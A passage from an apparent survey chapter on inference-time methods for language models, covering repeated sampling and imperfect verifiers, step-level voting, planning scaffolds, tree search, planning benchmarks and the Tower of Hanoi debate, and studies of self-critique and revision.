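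Coverage can exaggerate what a model knows, because it also counts lucky guesses. Random guessing on four-option questions reaches 94% coverage with ten attempts per question. Luck seems to have played a small part in the mathematics results. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains that reached correct answers to GSM8K questions, and judged the reasoning correct in over 90% of them.

The formula also overestimates coverage if testers use a model's average success rate. At an average of 10%, 20 attempts give 88% coverage if all the questions are equally hard. If the model always solves one question in ten and never solves the others, coverage stays at 10%. Real tests fall between these cases. Coverage often grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as many attempts.

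### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a scaffold keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The accepted answer is then right with probability

pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. Taking more samples raises the chance that some answer will pass, but not the chance that a passing answer is right. With τ = 100% and f = 5%, a model that is right half the time reaches 95% accuracy. A model that is right 5% of the time reaches only 51%, because it produces far more wrong answers that could pass.

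Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in short programming tasks. They used the original tests of the HumanEval benchmark as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs failed the larger set. Several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

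Drawing more samples can even be harmful if undetected errors do serious damage. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues tested, even with free computation. Easy tasks are usually passed within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. For some other model families, the number of wrong programs that passed increased much more slowly, and the best limit was much higher.

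These results also cast some doubt on the 56% for SWE-bench Lite. The same tests selected the winning attempts and graded them, so any wrong repair that passed counted as a success. A programmer fixing a new bug usually has no such tests ready.

A good verifier can be very useful when there are few samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, with N samples, false positives lower the success rate by at most N times their average probability. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, false positives lower the success rate by at most one percentage point over ten samples. Over thousands of samples, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

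Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones, since the scaffold can usually keep sampling. It is common in programming, where Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 contest problems had tests that rejected known correct solutions. Proof checkers avoid the accuracy ceiling because they do not accept invalid proofs, which makes formal mathematics unusually well suited to repeated sampling.

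### Voting at every step

Voting only on the final result of a long task does not stop errors from accumulating along the way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (November 2025) described a system called MAKER that votes on every step instead. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, reasoning models had to give the whole solution at once, and their success rate fell to zero soon after five or six disks.

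MAKER makes a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed strategy: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. No other history carries over, so the prompt stays short and old reasoning cannot interfere with later moves.

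For each move, the scaffold keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To calculate the reliability of this method, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. This is the worst case because all the wrong votes go to one answer.

Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, the odds that the right answer wins are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. The success rate per step is therefore

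1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a model that is right 99% of the time, each extra vote of required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead k | Chance of an error per step | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four votes takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average, because the model's answers to the same step rarely differ. The lead required for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

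Small steps are essential. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would produce a fully correct sequence about once in 23,000 attempts, so the scaffold would hardly ever receive two matching correct answers.

In the full experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. The model got around one in 1,000 moves wrong, and at that rate the formula predicts a 99.9% chance of completing the whole task. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

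The formula assumes that the samples for each step are independent. In a trial run on 10,000 random steps, the model made no mistake twice on the same step, but the full run had some correlated errors. Move 10,241 took 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg. To reduce such errors, the scaffold discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long replies were often a sign that the model was confused.

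### Why the steps must be known in advance

Meyerson and colleagues gave MAKER the strategy for solving the puzzle and decided what counted as a step. Each step had exactly one right answer, and a short description of the position contained everything needed to find it. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, so the experiment is evidence about reliable execution rather than about finding solutions.

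Most work is less orderly. A programmer looking for a bug does not know the steps beforehand, because each one depends on what the last turned up. Several edits may be equally good, so votes could split between them. If the plan is wrong, voting on each step will only make the agent carry out that plan more reliably.

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to remove this restriction by having models split up multiplication problems themselves and vote on how to split them. The system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication is an easy case, though, because it has a single right answer and divides naturally into smaller calculations.

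Voting can also fail when the model knows the steps. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces swap places along a line. An answer needed a lead of three votes to win. They again gave the model the strategy and had it make one move per call. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs when the puzzle took 143 moves, 16% when it took 168 and none when it took 195.

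The Tower of Hanoi suits voting because no move is especially hard for the model. In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini got nearly all the moves right but failed more than half the time on a few of them, and one such move is enough to ruin a run. On those moves, requiring a larger lead makes the right answer less likely to win. If the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time with a required lead of three, and under 2% of the time with a lead of ten.

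Pushkin and Abbé avoided many of these failures by giving the model slightly more context. Whenever samples disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the scaffold pooled the predictions for the disputed move. With this change, o4-mini completed 76% of the 195-move runs. Different models struggled with mostly different moves, so mixing models in the vote might also help.

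## Planning before and during the work

Voting on every step works only when someone has already worked out the steps, and for most tasks the agent has to find them itself. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. A scaffold can have the model plan once at the start, revise the plan during the work, explore several partial plans, or submit its plans to a program that checks them.

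### Planning first

A plan-then-execute agent separates planning from acting.

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and asks for a plan, before the model has used any tools.
2. The model returns a list of steps, or a description of the goals, inputs and expected outputs.
3. The scaffold adds this plan to the prompt of an ordinary agent loop, which does the work.
4. In many designs, a further call then checks the result and can send the agent back with corrections.

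The plan requires one extra call and takes up tokens in every later prompt. Its weakness is that the model writes it before opening a file or running a command, when it has the least information about the task.

In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman measured what this design adds when an agent turns raw data files into tables ready for analysis. The files contained traps that a careful analyst would mention. For example, a file on the S&P 500 index might list all member companies for a date in a single field. An agent that reads only the first name in each field produces a normal-looking table that tracks only one company.

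Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did the tasks both in a plain agent loop and in a scaffold that added planning, checking and retrying. The plan listed goals, likely input files and topics for the answer, and the agent could override the plan if the data contradicted it. With the scaffold, the share of relevant warnings that Haiku gave rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.82 in the plain loop, at about four times the list price per task.

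Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of the gain in score to planning, 48% to more tolerant reading of the submitted answers and 6% to the self-critique retry. Worse results on some tasks subtracted 10%. The split between planning and answer reading is uncertain because the plain loop had rejected some acceptable answers that Haiku wrapped in an extra layer of formatting, and most of those answers were no longer available for re-scoring. Formatting could account for 14% to 71% of the gain.

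The scaffold used 1.36 times as many tokens per task on average. It did not help two weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite strayed off task even with a plan to follow, and GPT-4o-mini filled its context window before it could submit a clean answer.

### Revising the plan during the work

An agent can also revise its plan as it works. The scaffold keeps the plan in the prompt, and after each action the model reads the result, rewrites the remaining steps if necessary and picks the next action. ReAct is the simplest version, in which the only plan is the thought the model writes before each action.

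Revising the plan lets the agent use what it learns, but in a 50-action task, replanning after every action means planning 50 times. Many scaffolds therefore replan only after a failure. This design fails when the model considers only its next action. Each action can then look sensible while the agent repeats itself without making progress.

How the scaffold presents the possible actions also affects performance. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, gave 16 models either a full list of available actions, such as "move apple to desk", or templates such as "move [object] to [object]". In the household game ALFWorld, which offers about 35 actions at a time, the models scored 33 points higher on average with full lists. In SciWorld, a text game of science experiments with about 500 actions, they scored 8 points higher with templates.

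### Searching a tree of partial solutions

Tree search keeps several partial solutions and develops the most promising ones. Shunyu Yao, who had also led the work on ReAct, and colleagues published a version called Tree of Thoughts in 2023. It works on problems that can be divided into steps. The scaffold calls the model to propose next steps, calls it again to score the resulting partial solutions, and keeps only the best few.

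Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 10, using each once. A step combines two numbers into one, so a solution takes three steps. The scaffold prompts the model for five possible next steps from each partial solution, scores each with one model call and keeps the best two.

| Step | Calls to propose | Calls to score | One path that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 − 6 = 4, leaving 3, 4, 4 |
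| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 3, 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 × 8 = 24 |

The search takes 20 calls, compared with one for a single chain of thought. The last step needs no scoring calls because ordinary code can check whether the result is 24. Scoring every proposal three times, to reduce the effect of a single bad judgement, raises the total to 50.

The scores are the weak point of tree search. If only one partial solution can lead to an answer, and each round of scoring keeps it 80% of the time, it survives two rounds 64% of the time. Tree search is also wasteful when a program can solve the problem. There are at most 3,888 ways to combine four numbers in three steps, and a computer can try them all almost instantly.

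Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the idea to agents that act in an environment. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each round has five stages.

1. The scaffold follows the tree from the start to a promising situation.
2. The model proposes several actions there, and the scaffold tries them.
3. The model scores the resulting situations, and the agent continues from the best one until the attempt ends.
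4. The scaffold updates the average score of every situation along the path.
5. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which later rounds can read.

To choose a path, the scaffold picks the branch with the highest value of

V + w√(ln N / n)

where V is the branch's average score, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the situation before it, and w sets how much the search favours neglected branches. With w = 1, a branch that averages 0.7 over eight visits gets 1.24, while one that averages 0.5 over two visits gets 1.57. The scaffold tries the second, because two visits are little evidence that it is worse.

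LATS can take thousands of model calls. Thirty rounds of ten steps take up to 3,000 if the agent considers five actions at each step and uses one call to propose each action and another to score it. LATS also needs an environment that the scaffold can return to an earlier state. The scaffold can easily restore a copy of a code repository, but it cannot take back an email that the agent has already sent.

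### Proposing plans to a checker

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models are better at suggesting plans than at verifying them. Their LLM-Modulo design uses other programs to verify the plans.

1. The model receives the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. Checkers test the plan against a formal description of the possible actions, and against other requirements such as deadlines.
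3. If a check fails, the scaffold sends the model a description of the fault and asks for a new plan.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes every check or the budget runs out.

Suppose a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London. If the plan puts unloading before driving, the checker reports that the truck is still in Paris. An external planner, a program that searches for plans, can also start from the model's draft and repair it.

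Checking usually takes little compute, so most of the compute goes to the model's repeated attempts. The feedback may improve each new attempt, but the model may also keep making the same mistake.

A sound checker never passes a plan that breaks the formal rules, but it can't catch problems that those rules leave out. If the rules omit a road closure, the checker will approve a plan that uses that road. Somebody also has to write the rules, which is practical for deliveries or factory schedules but much harder for a request such as "make this website easier to use".

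### Can models plan by themselves?

The case for external checkers rested on poor results from early models. PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, became the standard evidence. In its best-known part, Blocksworld, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The tasks had at most five blocks and could be solved in 16 steps or fewer, yet early models often failed. Some models solved none when meaningless words replaced the names of objects and actions.

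Newer models do far better on much larger problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. Classical planners, which search for plans using formal rules, had 30 minutes per task.

| Model or planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
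|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure despite the random names, so it may have drawn on familiar examples. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names than with normal ones.

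The classical planners still need much less computation. They ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds. The tests also accepted any valid plan, and classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) reached a much less favourable result with the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 board until they are in order. They gave four models 50 random boards and no tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than one board on its first attempts.

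GPT-5-Thinking did better with feedback. It solved 68% of the puzzles when it could resume from its last valid position up to three times and was given a description of its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. Solved puzzles took an average of about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens each.

In a final test, the scaffold listed the legal moves and asked for one move per call. No model solved any board within the 50-move limit, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. Schepanowski and Ling interpret this as weak planning. The test design also contributed, because each prompt contained only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. The model therefore had no record of its plan or of most positions it had visited.

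The type of puzzle may explain some of the gap between the two studies. Blocksworld can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks, a simple general strategy that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used. In the 8-puzzle, moving one tile into place often displaces another. Corrêa and colleagues also found the models weaker in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where GPT-5 solved 15 of 45 tasks and the best classical planner solved 22.

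### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models might face a fundamental barrier. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles that they could make steadily larger.

- Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude almost always solved five disks, which take 31 moves, but models began to fail at about eight, which take 255.
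- Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.
- Giving the models the solution method did not help.

Part of the evidence was faulty. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat, with restrictions on who may be together. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted these cases as failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with solvable cases only. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

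Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on output length. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room to list the moves for 12 disks, so Lawsen acknowledges that it cannot explain failures at eight or nine. He attributes those failures to models cutting their answers short to limit length. When asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials. Because the program is a standard textbook exercise, the results show that the models could reproduce the method but not that they could have discovered it.

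Shorter answers did not remove the problem. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, it still failed at around eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 made each move with a tool that returned the new position. Both failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution, often because they got stuck in loops. The study ran each test only once and used the models without their reasoning modes.

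Accumulating errors explain some of the decline, since each extra disk doubles the number of moves. But a constant risk of error per move would produce a more gradual decline than Apple found. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time would still solve nine disks 43% of the time, whereas most of the models Apple tested had collapsed before nine.

For some models, giving up explains many of the remaining failures. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where a model abandoned the puzzle as too long from cases where it tried and made a mistake. The puzzles had up to 12 disks and fitted within the models' token limits.

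| Model | Share of failures from giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Two of the models Apple tested are at the top of this table, which supports Lawsen's explanation for those two. Training on successful solutions without complaints about length cut the behaviour by more than half, so it is at least partly a habit. Most failures of the other four models were real mistakes.

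Later models can carry out much longer procedures, but they still make errors. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could look up and add numbers for 2,176 steps in one response, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2, like o4-mini, got a few moves wrong more than half the time in Checkers Jumping.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp declines on nine puzzles for a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It interprets an abrupt decline as a sign that models match patterns without reasoning. But a model that follows the right method and makes each Tower of Hanoi move with 99.9% accuracy would solve the puzzle 36% of the time with ten disks and only 2% with 12. A sharp drop could therefore come from either bad reasoning or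 good reasoning with occasional slips.

Apple's experiments still support a narrower finding, that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions without running code, even when given the method. This is mainly a failure of execution, and a scaffold can work around it by using code or by voting on every move, as MAKER did for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. The experiments do not establish a general limit on planning, and none of them included the models of late 2026.

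### When a plan does harm

If an agent never revises its plan, a mistake in the plan limits how good the later work can be. If the plan has an 80% chance of being sound, perfect execution still gives only an 80% chance of success. Suppose the agent plans its work on the assumption that a column of sales figures is in dollars, when it is in thousands of dollars. Every later table will contain the error, and the tables will still pass a test based on the same plan.

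An agent may also stick to a failing plan. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini a tool for running Python code and asked them to solve River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Both began with a flawed method. GPT-4o carried it out in Python and submitted an invalid solution, while o4-mini simulated the crossing, found that its method failed and switched to one that worked. This is a single example, but it shows why an agent with tools also has to use them to test its plan.

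Letting the agent depart from the plan reduces the danger but creates another. In some of the data tasks that went worse with planning, Haiku's plan correctly stated a constraint, the agent ignored it, and the checking stage missed the violation. In others, the plan identified an important decision but left it open, and the agent chose badly.

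## Self-critique and verification

Voting, tree search and planning all need something to judge the model's work. In self-critique, the model judges and revises its own work. Self-critique needs no answer key or test suite, so a scaffold can run it on almost any task. But its early successes on reasoning problems depended heavily on information from outside the model.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

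Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described a loop that uses one model throughout.

1. The model writes a first draft.
2. The scaffold sends the draft back to the model and asks for specific feedback.
3. The scaffold sends the model the task, the earlier drafts and the feedback, and the model writes a new draft.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to four times, or until the feedback signals that the work is good enough.

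In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its feedback, the model noted that this was slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it used in the next draft. No outside information enters the loop once it starts, although the prompts contain worked examples of useful feedback.

Self-Refine worked well where many answers are acceptable and some are better than others. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On school mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on these problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain was over five points when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong.

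*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) describes a loop for agents that can attempt a task several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds the latest one to three notes to the next prompt. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but failed to use the lamp. It wrote in its note that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt it went there first and succeeded.

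Outside information enters Reflexion when the scaffold decides whether an attempt has failed.

| Task | Source of the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The game reports success; a simple rule detects repeated actions and overlong attempts | 130 of 134 games solved over repeated trials |
| HotpotQA, with supporting text supplied | Comparison with the correct answer | GPT-4 rose from 68% to 80% |
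| HumanEval (Python) | Tests that the model writes and a computer runs | GPT-4 rose from 80% to 91% |

An ordinary user could not tell the model whether its HotpotQA answer was right without already knowing the answer. The programming result is more practical, since running a test gives the model information even if the model wrote the test. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with the full loop of tests and written reflection. Without tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and made harmful edits. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%.

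### When revision raises accuracy

Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability p. A critic flags wrong answers at rate t and right answers at rate f. The model rewrites only the flagged answers, and each new answer is right with probability r.

Revision fixes a share (1 − p)·t·r of all answers and breaks a share p·f·(1 − r). The change in accuracy is therefore

(1 − p)·t·r − p·f·(1 − r)

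For a model with p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the result depends on the critic.

| Critic | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5, f = 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6% | 64% |
| t = 0.3, f = 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9% | 57% |

If t and f are equal, the formula reduces to t(r − p). A critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones helps only if rewritten answers are more accurate than first answers. In general, revision raises accuracy when

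t / f > p(1 − r) / ((1 − p)r)

With r = 0.5, the critic must flag wrong answers more than 1.5 times as often as right ones if the model starts at 60% accuracy. If the model starts at 95%, the critic must flag wrong answers more than 19 times as often, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers that revision could make wrong.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the same condition in terms of the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and the share of right answers that it breaks, both of which testers can measure directly. This avoids assuming that r is the same for every question. In practice, right answers often come from easy questions, which the model may well get right again when it revises, while wrong answers tend to come from harder questions.

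### The negative results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Revision with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
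| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | Not reported |

In the last column, the scaffold used the answer key to stop as soon as the model answered correctly, so revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one and f was zero. Several earlier successes, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, had relied on this kind of help.

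A strong model can have little room to improve by revising its answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 questions right at first and 183 after one revision. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the revision must have changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues also found unfair comparisons in earlier work. Multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per question, while a simple majority vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. In a Self-Refine task that required a sentence containing a long list of given words, the feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than the first prompt. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after it.

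Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles where a program can check every answer. In graph colouring, for example, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The loops of critique and revision ran for up to 15 rounds.

| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic | 15 fresh attempts, checked by program |
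|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

As a critic, GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of correct colourings and 93.5% of incorrect ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a colouring was correct. In ordinary Blocksworld, the only puzzle where self-critique helped, it rejected 15% of correct plans and 81% of incorrect ones.

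The program's feedback in this table identified the first error in each answer. Except in Blocksworld, this helped little more than feedback that only marked the answer wrong. Fresh attempts with no feedback also did about as well on two of the four puzzles, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making many guesses and checking them reliably.

### Training models to correct themselves

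The models in these experiments had no specific training in revising their answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this skill in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first by having models imitate examples in which a wrong answer was followed by a right one. This failed because some models learned to fix the errors in the training examples but not the new errors they made themselves, while others learned to leave their first answer almost unchanged.

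The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second answers while its first answers stay close to those of the original model. In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. A program compares the answers with a key during training, but the model gets no such help afterwards.

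| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Almost all of this 15.6-point change came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong answers. Revision also improved on voting alone. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5.

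Reasoning models often backtrack without being asked. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' chains of thought to see if they would recover. Qwen3-4B explicitly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH cases. DeepSeek's R1 models rarely corrected the error in writing on GSM8K, but in 55% to 78% of cases they left it in place and still reached the right answer. A critic that reads only the chain of thought could therefore flag a mistake that the model has already worked around.

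An external reflection loop adds less to reasoning models. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) compared Reflexion with a plain ReAct loop in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*. With Reflexion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 60% to 80% at writing plans, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 94% to 100%. The stronger reasoning models usually levelled off after one or two rounds, while ordinary models needed four or five. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the loop overlaps with the reasoning these models already do, but a model that starts at 94% also has little room to improve.

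### Tests of newer models

Newer models can sometimes correct themselves without help, especially when answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

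The gains were less reliable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation. A vote among several answers, using the same amount of computation, might have done as well.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Prompts that pushed harder for a change of answer were more harmful to accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising from 17% to 43%. It had so few right answers at the start that its accuracy rose sharply even though revision made 19% of them wrong.

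Zhang also trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. In other cases the classifier blocked useful revisions. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

Repeating the critic's judgement does not necessarily make it reliable. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) collected nine verdicts per round and tested three rules, which revised the answer when any, most or all of the verdicts were negative. All three rules broke more answers than they fixed.

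Errors may also become harder to fix as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that strong models have already eliminated the shallow mistakes. By contrast, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that newer models are better at real self-correction, though further rounds bring diminishing returns.

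A more fundamental objection is that a model cannot learn anything new by rereading its own answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same questions and the same chance to revise. On multiple-choice mathematics, people improved from 83% to 88% on average, but for four of the five models, the results of revising were statistically indistinguishable from those of answering again from scratch. When the task was to predict film ratings from reviews, revision made people more accurate and all five models less accurate.

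Tao and colleagues conclude that revision without outside information cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer. But the answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a model that gets it wrong may lack computation rather than information. A second pass supplies more computation, as chain of thought does. The people in the experiment also improved without outside information. The results are good evidence that these models revised badly, but they do not establish that revision must fail.

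### Checks from outside the model

Running a program shows what it does, and the model can use the error message to repair it. A formal proof checker such as Lean goes further by accepting only proofs in which every step is valid. Because a sound and complete checker never rejects a right answer, revising rejected answers cannot lower accuracy. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the user intended.

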